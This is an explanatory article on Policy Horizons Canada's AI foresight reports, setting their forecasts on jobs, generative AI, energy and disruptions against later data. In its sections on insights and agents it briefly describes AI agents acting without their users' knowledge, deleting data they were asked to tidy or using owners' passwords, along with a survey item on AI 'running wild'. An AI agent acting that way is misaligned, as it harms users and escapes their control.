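# Policy Horizons Canada and its foresight on artificial intelligence

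## The organization and its early studies of technology and work

Policy Horizons Canada is the Government of Canada's strategic foresight organization. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several plausible futures, which planners use to test their current plans and assumptions, not to predict which future will come. The staff, federal public servants in Ottawa, have written about artificial intelligence since at least 2012. At first they treated it as one of several technologies that might change how Canadians work. Later they published work specifically on AI, including the scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026).

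Policy Horizons Canada aims to strengthen government decision making by giving departments a future-oriented mindset, according to its *About Us* page. It publishes no commentary on the government's policy decisions, and its reports carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the government's views. Its current work falls into four areas, listed in *Policy Horizons work*: AI Futures, Economic Futures, Social Futures and Governance Futures.

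Policy Horizons is part of Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), the federal department for labour and social programs. Its director general, Kristel Van der Elst, formerly headed strategic foresight at the World Economic Forum. The organization reports to the minister through ESDC's deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant. It takes direction from a Deputy Minister Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy minister of ESDC and a deputy secretary to the cabinet from the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Ten of the 13 other members are senior officials from Finance, Justice, Health, Global Affairs and elsewhere in government, including the head of the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency. The remaining three come from Polytechnique Montréal, Algoma University and the Brookings Institution.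 Some of these names may be out of date, because the page that lists them gives the minister a title that no longer matches the "Minister of Jobs and Families" in ESDC's *Briefing package for the Deputy minister of Labour* (2026).

The organization began as the Policy Research Initiative, which aimed to strengthen policy research capacity in Canada. According to Policy Options' *The coolest government org you've never heard of* (2017), it dates from Jean Chrétien's years as prime minister (1993 to 2003), when it belonged to the Privy Council Office. It took its present name under Stephen Harper (2006 to 2015) and moved to the department that later became ESDC. It has since moved back to the Privy Council Office and then returned to the department. The oldest foresight study in its archive dates from 2011, so it had turned from general policy research to foresight by then. Several Ottawa officials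 told the magazine's reporter that they had never heard of the organization or believed the Harper government had closed it.

### How a study proceeds

The staff of Policy Horizons Canada follow their own procedure, which they teach in a manual that opens with *Module 1*. A team first frames its topic broadly, because the surprises that upset a policy often start outside that policy's field. It then uses reading and interviews to collect officials' and commentators' current assumptions about the topic, and sets them aside until the end.

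The next step is scanning, the search for "weak signals", small signs of something new that do not yet amount to a trend. In 2017 the staff did some of this in a weekly meeting called Scan Club, to which they invited officials from other departments. The Policy Options reporter watched participants at one session discuss the news that Shell was buying an electric-car charging company. They reasoned that petrol stations might become obsolete, which could leave municipalities with empty, contaminated sites. Because charging takes longer than filling a tank, they thought a new kind of roadside shopping might develop around it. They also considered that roads that charge cars as they drive could make charging stations unnecessary.

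After collecting signals, the team maps the system under study. Each participant sketches how the parts connect, and the group tries to merge the sketches. The team selects as "change drivers" the signals likely to disrupt at least one part of the system. It traces each driver's second-, third- and fourth-order effects and looks at how the drivers affect one another. It then writes scenarios, each describing one plausible future. For each scenario, the team chooses an underlying logic, uses it to deduce the state of each driver, and then uses the drivers to deduce the state of each part of the system.

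In the last step, the team checks whether each of the initial assumptions would hold in every scenario and rewrites the weak ones. It also lists the problems that existing policies and institutions are not ready for. A study takes 2 to 12 months, about half of it spent scanning and interviewing, and a major one can involve hundreds of interviews.

The manual acknowledges that many foresight workshops are creative without being strategically useful, and it cites the researcher Rafael Popper's complaint that practitioners often choose their methods by intuition or out of inexperience. Its fixed sequence of steps is meant to make the work more disciplined, but the most important step, deciding which signals matter, still depends on the team's judgement.

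### Why a scenario cannot be scored like a forecast

A forecast extends past data to estimate the most likely future, often with an upper and a lower limit. Anyone can later compare the estimate with the outcome. If a forecaster assigns probabilities to many events, a stricter test is to check whether, for example, about 70% of the events rated 70% likely happened.

Scenarios can't be checked in this way. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6 Scenarios and Results* (2018) defines them as descriptions of plausible alternative futures, and they come without probabilities. In the most common technique, which the oil company Shell made famous, a team takes two important uncertainties, such as high or low prosperity and high or low security, and describes a future for each of the four combinations. At least three of the four will not happen, so a scenario that doesn't come true is not an error. Policy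 Horizons' own method allows more than two drivers, but the same reasoning applies to the scenarios it produces.

Readers can still check whether a set of scenarios included anything close to what happened, and whether the rewritten assumptions were better than the old ones, but these tests are loose. Statements with numbers and dates, which the publications also contain outside the scenarios, allow a firmer test. A development that appears in every scenario of a set is also, in effect, a forecast.

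### MetaScan 3 and the spread of temporary work

In 2012, Policy Horizons Canada examined digital technologies, including AI, in *MetaScan 2*. The 45-page sequel, *MetaScan 3* (2013), added biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience, and examined how all four fields could disrupt Canada's economy and society within 10 to 15 years. The team interviewed more than 90 experts for it. The web edition followed in March 2014.

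Its examples of AI included Apple's Siri, Facebook's facial recognition and automated stock trading. The paper described existing AI as task-specific and predicted that computers would next learn general knowledge they could use in new situations. It was right about the direction but gave no date. Its dated forecasts concern hardware. For instance, it expected that by 2028 a package with the performance of a 2013 smartphone could cost as little as $2 to make, so that sensors would be nearly everywhere and AI could recognize people by face and gait. The interviewees listed under neuroscience, AI and robotics include many brain scientists and several roboticists, but not Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who were already working in Canada on the neural networks from which today's systems descend.

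The paper was more definite about work. It predicted that the new technologies would raise productivity with fewer workers, and that the next decade could be one of "jobless growth". Fewer jobs might also mean fewer taxpayers, and so less money to redistribute. Under the heading "Temporary jobs become the norm", the paper reported that temporary jobs made up 13.6% of the labour force in 2012 and were growing three times faster than traditional jobs. The assumption collected at the start was that full-time jobs with good salaries and pensions would return once the economic downturn eased. In the last step of the method, the paper replaced this with the view that project work and other non-standard jobs would probably become more common. Such jobs need not be precarious if governments found a new social contract for freelancers. The paper listed options including a basic income and the Danish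 combination of easy hiring and firing with a strong safety net.

The study closes with four scenarios, with imagined headlines from 2028. In the first, everybody is cautious about new technology and growth is slow. In the second, business sets the pace while the public worries. In the third, governments and firms plan together, and an updated social contract gives workers time to retrain. In the fourth, competition is fierce, but open-source innovation spreads the gains more evenly. Insecure or non-standard work is growing in the first three scenarios, and in the fourth a standing system of income and training support cushions constant change. The study in effect forecasts insecure work, since it is nearly constant across the scenarios while the response to it varies.

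That forecast has not come true. Canada had 2,169,600 temporary employees and 16,148,000 permanent ones in 2025, according to Statistics Canada figures reproduced in the data company CEIC's *Canada Labour Force Survey*. The permanent total was the highest since the series began in 1997. Temporary workers made up 11.8% of employees, down from 13.6% in 2012. If the forecast's 13.6% referred to the whole labour force, which also includes the self-employed and the unemployed, the comparable 2025 share is even lower.

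More recently, the share of workers in temporary jobs has risen, but only by 0.3 percentage points over the year to August 2026, according to the union Unifor's *Labour Market Insights* (2026). At that rate, it would take about six years to return to its 2012 level. Canada added 216,500 jobs over those 12 months, and temporary roles accounted for most of the growth, according to Better Dwelling's *Most of Canada’s Employment Gains Are Temporary, 4x The Normal Share*.

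The comparison leaves out self-employed freelancers who find work through apps, because the survey sorts only employees into temporary and permanent. *MetaScan 3* was very much concerned with freelancers. It was also right that temporary work is insecure. According to Statistics Canada's *Quality of Employment in Canada*, 22.8% of temporary employees in April 2025 thought they might lose their job within six months, compared with 5.8% of permanent employees.

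### Canada 2030 and borrowed numbers

Canada 2030, a project of the mid-2010s, produced short "scans" of emerging issues, among other things. Inter-American Dialogue's *Policy Horizons Canada* lists scans from 2016 on government, infrastructure and sustainability. The scan on employment, Policy Horizons Canada's *The Changing Nature of Work* (June 2016), looks 10 to 15 years ahead and contains no scenarios. The staff worked mostly from press articles and other organizations' research, and interviewed employees of one online freelancing platform.

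Their central idea was "unbundling", the splitting of jobs into ever smaller pieces. They drew it as a ladder that descends from the career through full-time and part-time jobs, contracts and projects (on average $200) to the single task (median $5) and the microtask (median five cents). On the next rung a human and an AI share the task, and on the last a machine does all of it. Adopting AI and robots could make jobs scarce, and global competition for online work could worsen the scarcity and lower Canadian incomes over time. The staff also saw gains in flexibility and in new kinds of work, and noted that experts disagreed about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

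The scan cites estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation in the next 10 to 20 years: 47% in the United States, 35% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Japan, 40% in Australia and 54% in the European Union. None is Policy Horizons' own, and there is none for Canada. The American figure comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated how susceptible occupations were to computerization, not how many jobs would disappear. The British figure comes from the same two researchers, so the five estimates are not fully independent. The scan's forecasts for online freelancing have even weaker support. One platform's staff expected more than a billion users within ten years, and another company expected freelancers' earnings to grow tenfold in six years.

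The staff made only one dated forecast of their own about AI, in a footnote. They considered machine translation already "remarkable" and thought it would probably be near perfect by 2030. They expected that translation, together with better internet access and remote-controlled robots, would open Canadian work to competitors abroad and bring wages for similar work closer together across countries.

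Policy Horizons also took part in Canada Beyond 150, a program that trained federal public servants in foresight from June 2017 to March 2018. A team of nine participants from different departments wrote Policy Horizons Canada's *The future of work* (2018), which explores how automation, remote presence and an aging population might still lead to prosperity and social inclusion.

### The 2019 reports and the erosion of jobs

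In June 2019 Policy Horizons Canada published two linked reports. *The Next Digital Economy* was a foresight study of how technology could change what people produce and consume, where and by whom. The announcement, preserved in New Kerala's *Policy Horizons Canada releases The Future of Work and The Next Digital*, lists trade, taxation and social supports among the policies that could be affected. *The Future of Work: Five Game Changers* applied that analysis to employment, drawing on research, interviews and workshops with federal departments and outside experts. It describes five large shifts and their policy implications, rather than scenarios.

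Three of these extend earlier work. Pay by the task would replace pay by the hour, blockchain and AI would remove the need for human go-betweens such as brokers, and people would earn in one place while living in another. The supporting figures are mostly American. A 2018 study of 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny online tasks, found a median wage of about US$2 an hour, with 96% of workers earning less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

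The other two shifts concern AI directly. The authors argued that it was dangerous to assume that a job was safe because it was too complex for a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks, and once machines do some of them, fewer people can do the rest. In long-haul trucking, for example, an autonomous truck might drive the highway while humans handle the shorter, harder stretches at either end. Earlier waves of automation hit one sector at a time, so workers could move to similar jobs elsewhere, but software that can do a task in one sector can do it in all of them at once. The authors thought this might break the standard economic model, in which wages adjust, workers retrain and employment recovers.

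Their argument about knowledge work has held up better than their examples. Expertise is scarce because a firm has to find, train and pay each additional expert, whereas it can copy software at almost no cost. Firms could therefore add capacity by "cut and paste" instead of "hire and train", and grow without creating jobs, in medicine as much as in data entry. Their evidence for this in 2019 was thin. Citing a 2013 magazine article, they reported that IBM's Watson diagnosed lung cancer with 90% accuracy, against 50% for doctors, but they also noted that AI could still mistake a Chihuahua puppy for a blueberry muffin. They did not claim to know which skills would keep their value. Van der Elst called that question "the nut that needs to be cracked" in Policy Options' *five game changers that could shape the future of work* (2019).

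In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, both in occupations potentially exposed to AI and in other occupations. TD Economics, the research arm of a large bank, compared sectors over almost the same period and found no clear relation between how widely a sector had adopted AI and how fast its employment grew.

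Growth without hiring, however, would probably affect job seekers before it reduced employment. An analysis by the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations were increasingly struggling to find a job. This is consistent with the 2019 argument but does not establish it. Mehdi and Frenette consider it unclear whether recent trends reflect AI, the labour market's adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change, trade tensions with the United States, or some mixture. The 2019 paper uses "could" throughout and gives no year by which the erosion should be visible, so data that end in December 2025 cannot refute its argument either.

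## The generative AI brief of 2023 and the disruptions survey of 2024

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the staff of Policy Horizons Canada published *The Future of Generative AI*, a short brief on AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. It considers what might happen within five years of ChatGPT's launch, or by late 2027. The brief lists things to know and discusses possible effects, but contains no scenarios. The staff drew on reading and interviews. Five of the seven experts they name came from universities, one from the Brookings Institution and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Others chose to remain anonymous.

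The brief makes eight general points:

1. Generative AI makes errors that are hard to detect. Language models may look as intelligent as people, but they are "more akin to well-developed autocomplete systems". Some prominent researchers doubted that the errors had a technical fix short of a new kind of AI.
2. The training data may infringe privacy and intellectual property rights. Canada's and Italy's privacy regulators were investigating ChatGPT, and artists and Getty Images were suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Court rulings could undermine the basis on which the technology works.
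3. The same data may perpetuate bias, since the internet overrepresents English speakers and outsiders cannot inspect closed models.
4. Generative AI could still speed up science and raise productivity.
5. Canada may find it hard to keep the gains at home, because American companies dominate, domestic computing power is short and storing Canadians' data abroad carries legal risks.
6. Nobody knows who will make the money. Free, open models could undercut closed ones, and the owners of the infrastructure are among the best placed.
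7. Rapid development and gaps in regulation could create unforeseen risks. Rules at the time dealt with finished products, and developers did not have to identify their training data.
8. The technology uses a lot of energy and water. One estimate put all information and communication technology at 2.5 to 3.7% of global greenhouse gas emissions, more than commercial flights.

The staff then discuss three areas of impact, starting with critical infrastructure. Most Canadian data centres are in Montreal and Toronto, so a serious event in either city could cut off the internet in large parts of the country. Canada's cheap hydroelectricity and cool climate might attract more data centres, which would compete with solar panels and batteries for minerals.

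The brief sorts occupations by their exposure to AI. Creative and language work, such as graphic design and copywriting, is the most exposed, and AI might automate some of it completely. AI is more likely to assist accountants, engineers, software developers and policy analysts than to replace them, and it would affect the trades least. The brief adds, however, that AI might partly or fully automate many coding tasks, which could bring lower wages and layoffs in well-paid technology jobs. Professional liability would slow adoption in medicine, law and finance. If only large organizations could afford specialized models, "megafirms" might appear in fields such as law that had none before.

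The third area is content. Cheap, professional-quality production could help people with disabilities, for instance through an app that describes a blind user's surroundings. It could also let amateurs make convincing feature-length films that spread misinformation or hatred.

### The brief against events

"Autocomplete" is a fair description of how a language model generates text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but a poor guide to what the model can do. The brief itself quotes a paper that rated GPT-4's coding favourably against that of an average software engineer. The staff added that larger models "may continue to surprise", but they did not discuss AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf and have since become central to software work.

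The claim about coding tasks has held up well. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google is not typical, and no one has measured the share for the whole industry. The company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

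AI adoption does not automatically lead to lower wages and layoffs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and estimated the effects of AI tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This fits the first of the brief's eight points, about errors that are hard to detect, better than its warning about layoffs. However, the brief's five-year period is not over, and it says only that job losses "could" happen.

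The brief's firmest number is its forecast that data centres will grow tenfold from 2022 to 2032, but the endnote cites a forecast for the market in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Global Market Insights' *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market* puts that market at $40 billion in 2022 and $400 billion in 2032, including chips for uses such as cars and 3D graphics.

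Tenfold growth was much too low a forecast for chip sales. In the three months to October 25, 2026, the chip designer NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business, a rate of about $430 billion a year. Some of that is for networking equipment, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but one company's sales have reached roughly the level forecast for the whole market six years later.

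Tenfold looks much too high as a forecast for data centres, at least measured by electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, after growing 12% a year for five years, which implies about 330 in 2022. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA gives 485 for 2025 and projects 950 for 2030, nearly three times the 2022 level. Tenfold growth would mean about 3,300 by 2032. Computing work is growing far faster than electricity use, because the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

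The difference between three times and ten times is large for a department planning power supply, and the brief uses its figure to introduce that kind of concern. Its sourcing is careless elsewhere too. The endnote for the claim that Canada has cheap hydroelectricity leads to a magazine article about a man accused of plotting to blow up Amazon data centres.

### The 2024 survey

A year later, the staff took up the much broader question of what the government should be ready for, whatever the cause. Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) assesses 35 "disruptions", possible events or circumstances that would change how society functions, for better or worse. They range from a world war to an economic boom in the North. The staff compiled the list from a literature review, interviews with experts, conversations with policy makers and workshops with foresight practitioners.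 They described each disruption briefly in the present tense, as if it had already happened.

About 500 people then answered a survey. They rated each disruption from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact if it occurred. They also estimated the number of years within which it would occur, from 1 to "10+". For each of seven disruptions that the staff had selected in advance, respondents named two others that would become more likely if it happened.

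"People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first overall, with a time horizon of three years. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth, with a time horizon of six years. The table combines the overall ranking with the separate top tens for likelihood and impact. A dash means the disruption is outside that top ten.

| Disruption | Overall rank | Years | Likelihood rank | Impact rank |
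|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency response is overwhelmed | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 6 | 10 | – |
| Vital natural resources are scarce | 7 | 8 | – | 10 |
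| Downward social mobility is the norm | 8 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Healthcare systems collapse | 9 | 6 | – | 3 |
| Democratic systems break down | 10 | 6 | – | 9 |

Only four disruptions are in the top ten for both likelihood and impact, as the trade magazine Canadian Government Executive (2025) pointed out. AI is not one of them, since it ranked tenth for likelihood and no higher than eleventh for impact. It still came sixth overall because many of the disruptions above it on one list did badly on the other. World war, for example, ranked first for impact but missed the top ten both for likelihood and overall. Respondents therefore considered the AI disruption fairly likely and fairly serious, but not outstanding in either respect.

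### What "runs wild" means

The definition of the AI item describes AI that advances fast and spreads everywhere while society fails to keep pace and the public has little grasp of who uses it, where or how. Although the item's title suggests machines that have escaped human control, neither its definition nor any of the other 34 disruptions describes loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

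The staff add a paragraph on possible consequences, including developers cutting corners under competitive pressure, regulators falling behind, and AI exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Several of the concerns come from the 2023 brief, such as bias, energy and water use, and training data that infringe privacy and intellectual property. The report does not include the questionnaire, so readers cannot tell whether respondents saw this paragraph, only the definition, or little more than the title.

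The ranking is therefore not evidence of how seriously Canadian officials took loss of control in 2024. Respondents who went by the definition were rating a problem of speed and public understanding, and unsurprisingly thought a world war or the collapse of healthcare would be worse. The placing of "AI runs wild" sixth of 35 does not show that officials were alarmed about loss of control, nor does its absence from the top ten for impact show that they were relaxed about it.

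The definition also makes the six-year horizon hard to check because it sets no threshold for when society has failed to keep up. The IEA reports that the major model providers tripled their active users in a single year, so part of what the definition describes had arrived well before 2030. But two people could look at the same country in 2030 and disagree about whether the disruption had occurred. The first-ranked disruption, whose three-year horizon ends in 2027, has the same weakness.

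AI also matters to items on the list other than its own. The top-ranked disruption is partly about AI, since its definition refers to a flood of content from both people and AI, and the staff put more powerful generative tools first among its possible causes. The ranking would look different if the staff had combined the two items or divided AI into five.

### Who answered, and what an average can show

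Policy Horizons Canada describes the respondents as "stakeholders, colleagues, and foresight experts across the Government of Canada and beyond". It does not report how many belonged to each group, how many people it invited or how many knew anything about AI. The respondents were probably people a foresight office could easily contact, who may well read the same reports and share the same worries. They are not a sample of Canadians, public servants or AI researchers. Each also rated subjects from antibiotic resistance to space law, so most of them must have answered most items as informed non-specialists.

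The published results are averages, with no measure of how much respondents disagreed. An average likelihood of 3.5 could mean that nearly everyone chose 3 or 4, or that half chose 5 and half chose 2. The spread of answers would have been useful to know for AI, because informed people disagree sharply about it. The ratings also can't be scored for accuracy later, as a forecaster's percentages can, because one respondent may use a 4 to mean a 60% chance and another to mean 90%.

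Small differences in rank may also reflect only chance. If the 500 had been a random sample and their ratings typically varied by about one point, chance could move each average by almost a tenth of a point in either direction, enough to reorder disruptions with close scores.

The survey's estimates of when disruptions might occur are even weaker evidence. Policy Horizons Canada notes that respondents expected none of the 35 disruptions within two years, and none in ten years or more, but this is largely a result of averaging. A disruption could average ten years only if practically every respondent chose the top of the scale, while one answer of 2 and another of 10 average to 6. Four of the top ten disruptions have a horizon of exactly six years, close to the middle of the scale. The estimate of about six years for AI may therefore reflect a shared expectation, or it may be the average of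 widely differing answers.

The staff did not treat the ranking as final. They named eight other disruptions, none of them about AI, as "underanticipated", meaning that they deserved more thought than the survey results suggested. These include a world war, a civil war in the United States and the failure of antibiotics.

### The "perfect storm"

The report describes six disruptions as "highly interconnected": AI runs wild, people cannot tell what is true, cyberattacks disable infrastructure, democratic systems break down, emergency response is overwhelmed, and billionaires run the world. The staff argue that these links make the probability of each "even greater" than its rating, and that feedback loops among them could result in a "perfect storm". They write that society "might be approaching" a world in which all six have happened.

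The survey question can't establish a feedback loop. It required respondents to name two connected disruptions, so it would have produced links even if everyone had thought the connections were weak. The answers can show which connections come to mind most often, but they don't measure strength, and a feedback loop needs influences strong enough to keep reinforcing one another. The staff also chose the seven starting points. Their six disruptions include the one ranked tenth overall but leave out biodiversity loss, which ranked second. Just before presenting the links, the staff state that these "do not imply a cause-and-effect relationship", which a feedback loop requires.

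It is also a mistake to think that a link between two disruptions makes either one more likely on its own. Suppose two disruptions each have a 50% chance of occurring. If they are unrelated, there is a 25% chance that both occur and a 25% chance that neither does. Now suppose they are linked, so that the second has an 80% chance if the first occurs and a 20% chance if it does not. The second still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both occur rises to 40%, and so does the chance that neither does. The higher chance of both occurring is a good reason to plan for combinations.

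The staff's reasoning would work if respondents had rated each disruption as though none of the others would happen. The probabilities would then be too low, and the links between disruptions would be a reason to raise them. But the report does not say that respondents were told to do this, and someone rating the chance that people will lose track of what is true has very likely already thought about AI.

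### What the report was for

Much of this criticism would matter less if readers used the report only as Policy Horizons Canada intended. The organization says the disruptions are plausible but "not guaranteed to occur", the list is not comprehensive, and the possible implications are meant to provoke reflection. The report gives officials questions to work through, such as which disruptions fall within their responsibilities and whether their current policies would still work if they occurred. Whether AI ranks sixth or ninth hardly matters for that purpose. A department that had never considered how it would operate if AI were widespread and poorly understood could learn something by doing so.

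The web edition adds that the futures presented are "neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies". The staff probably added that sentence later, since it is missing from the PDF that Policy Horizons Canada published and from the disclaimer that the website Unpublished.ca copied when it reposted the report's opening on May 17, 2024. But the report effectively makes forecasts, though vague ones, when it ranks disruptions by likelihood, attaches a number of years to each of the top ten, and describes six disruptions as more probable than they appear.

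Repeating the survey would have made the numbers more useful, because changes in the same group's ratings can be informative even when ratings from a single survey are not. The federal publications catalogue lists *Disruptions on the Horizon* as an annual periodical, but in June 2026 it showed only the 2024 issue.

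## The Foresight on AI reports of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, after the survey, Policy Horizons Canada published *Foresight on AI: Policy considerations*, which covers AI alone. It contains ten "insights", short claims about how AI might develop. For each one, it describes the situation today, possible futures and the implications for policy. A year later, *Scenarios for an AI-enabled World* added four scenarios.

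A team of seven prepared the 2025 report as part of an interdepartmental project on the future of AI. They reviewed the literature, talked to officials and held long conversations with AI experts, 38 of whom they thank by name. Most of the 38 are academics, many of whom study law, communication or the social effects of technology. None works for OpenAI, Google or another developer of the largest models. As in 2013, the list does not include Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly by 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

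The ten insights are:

1. AI could break the internet's business model, because AI tools that fetch content for people don't look at advertisements.
2. AI could give non-state actors abilities that only states used to have, and overwhelm security organizations.
3. Lack of trust could slow the adoption of AI.
4. Bias in AI may never go away, partly because people disagree about what is fair.
5. AI may never predict human behaviour well enough to justify the costs.
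6. Smaller models could run on common devices such as phones.
7. "Smart" homes, cars and public places could become hard to understand or avoid.
8. AI could further erode privacy.
9. Data about children could follow them into adult life.
10. AI could change how people relate to one another, and some may come to prefer AI companions.

### Predictions about individuals

The fifth insight is about predictive optimization, the use of AI predictions from past data to make decisions about individuals. More than 500 American schools use the Navigate model to predict how students will do, and American social workers have used AI to decide which child-welfare calls to investigate. Such a model spares an institution the hard work of writing its own rules, for instance about what should trigger a fraud investigation. Its output also looks more objective than a rule written by an official.

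Policy Horizons Canada reports that some AI engineers consider these predictions only slightly better than a coin flip. The models learn from past data, so they miss new causes of behaviour. That data also reflects past injustice, such as arrests that result from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. A focus on prediction can also distract from causes. Simpler wording on court summonses reduced the number of people who failed to appear, and a model built to identify likely absentees would not have suggested that change.

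Even a fairly accurate model can do a lot of damage when it is used to detect something rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 families are committing fraud, and a model flags 80% of the guilty families and 10% of the innocent ones. It flags 1,600 guilty families and 9,800 innocent ones, so 86% of the flagged families are innocent.

The staff's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. The tax authority had adopted a self-learning system to predict benefits fraud. In the staff's account, the AI wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. Some families lost their homes, more than 3,000 children were taken from their parents, and some victims killed themselves.

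This account blames the software too much. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the system gave each application a risk score and officials reviewed the high-scoring ones without knowing the reason for the score. The authorities also interpreted the law harshly and demanded the whole benefit back for small errors. The case is still good evidence for the insight, but a better algorithm alone would not have prevented the harm.

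The staff imagine several futures. Some governments might ban predictive optimization after costly failures, while private firms keep using it without the public knowing. Others might keep it because the people it harms can't easily go to court, or because they have already spent too much to stop. Some institutions might use the predictions to offer help instead. The main implication is that early savings could be spent on retraining models and on litigation and compensation, including in cases under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

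A department considering such a system could use this advice, but the insight lacks a comparison with people. Caseworkers also predict badly, so a model only slightly better than chance might still match them.

### Small models and rules about size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers can compress a large model into a smaller one that keeps most of its performance and needs much less computing power. The example in the sixth insight is Phi-3, a Microsoft model from early 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters. It performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the late-2022 model behind the original ChatGPT. The staff put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, which would make Phi-3 46 times smaller. That ratio is uncertain because OpenAI published the 175 billion figure for the earlier GPT-3 and never gave one for GPT-3.5.

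Policy Horizons Canada describes a future in which thousands of models run on phones and tiny computers. Amateurs, startups or criminals could adapt them from open models, without safety measures and without any authority knowing. But a model on a person's own device can keep data private, and a small business could tailor one to its needs.

A rule that covers only large models uses size as a stand-in for what a model can do. If a model one-fiftieth the size later has the abilities that worried the regulator, the rule won't cover it. And once people have downloaded a model, no company can switch off their copies on a regulator's orders.

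The argument is weaker if new abilities keep appearing in the largest models first, because a rule for those models would still give a government some warning of what will soon run on phones, though it could not stop the spread. In the Phi-3 example, the small model matched the large one about a year and a half later. The staff leave room for such a rule, since they doubt only regulations "focused only on large AI models".

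### Non-state actors

The second insight is based on the claim that AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, for example by helping people with little programming skill write malicious software. Policy Horizons Canada suggests that small groups could in future use AI to track police and military forces from public data, produce malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, or send swarms of cheap drones against air defences. Security organizations could fall behind, and failures to protect the public could weaken trust in institutions. Private AI firms could become the main players in cybersecurity and intelligence.

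Part of the evidence was a year old when the report appeared. The staff wrote that the best open models were only marginally less capable than GPT-4 Turbo, which they treated as the most powerful general-purpose AI. Their source was a public ranking they consulted on February 19, 2024. By February 2025, OpenAI had released two stronger models, GPT-4o and o1. The claim about open models still held, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had openly released R1 in January 2025, and it came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and coding.

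The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already assessed the same risk in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024). It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and to make attacks easier for novice criminals. This supports the staff's view that AI lowers the barriers to attack, but not the idea that security organizations would be overwhelmed. The agency expected the threat to 2025 to come from existing tactics evolving and improving, not from new kinds of attack.

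The seventh insight contains a much less accurate figure. In a report published in 2025, the staff wrote that the number of connected devices "could reach 75 billion by 2025". The market research firm IoT Analytics put the number at about 21 billion that year. As in the 2023 brief, the staff had taken a striking figure from another source without checking whether it was still plausible.

### The later insights

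Policy Horizons Canada called its February 2025 report the first of the project. It published further insights the same year as separate short papers, numbered from 11 onwards. By 2026 it counted 20 insights under the title *Foresight on AI: Policy Considerations*.

The eleventh, Policy Horizons Canada's *AI could delay the green transition* (2025), is about AI's demand for energy and water. Canada could benefit from this demand if it attracts greener data centres. *AI and neurotechnology* (2025) covers devices that read or stimulate the nervous system, which could improve health but also threaten privacy in new ways. *AI could accelerate the development and deployment of robots* (2025) is about how AI might move robots beyond the controlled factory settings where they have worked for decades.

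In its twelfth insight, *AI could become more reliable and transparent* (2025), Policy Horizons Canada says developers might combine neural networks, which find patterns in data, with older "symbolic" AI, which follows explicit rules that people can read. Such hybrids could make fewer factual errors and give a bank's customer the real reason for a refused loan. Policy Horizons also warns that as errors become rarer and less obvious, organizations may check less and miss the ones that remain.

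The thirteenth, Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), covers AI agents, which the 2023 brief left out. In its example, an agent arranges a dinner by comparing calendars with a friend's agent, reserving a table and ordering a car. Agents could displace brokers, assistants and caseworkers, and advertisers might start to target agents instead of people. Criminals could hide behind chains of "shell agents", much as they do behind shell companies. An agent could also act without its user's knowledge or choose the wrong action, such as ordering bandages when it should have called an ambulance.

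At the end of 2025, an open-source project called OpenClaw let people run such agents, which act without direct instructions and work with the files and applications on users' computers, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026). Within months it had drawn security warnings, because the agents could do things nobody had intended and were vulnerable to cyberattack. An agent asked to tidy an email folder might delete it, and one with full permissions could use its owner's passwords and payment details. The staff had foreseen both the product and its typical failure in a paper whose latest dated source is from May 2024.

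### The four scenarios

The 2026 report draws on the insights to present four scenarios, each with comics, short stories or mock documents from the imagined future. Policy Horizons Canada then lists the policy implications of each scenario.

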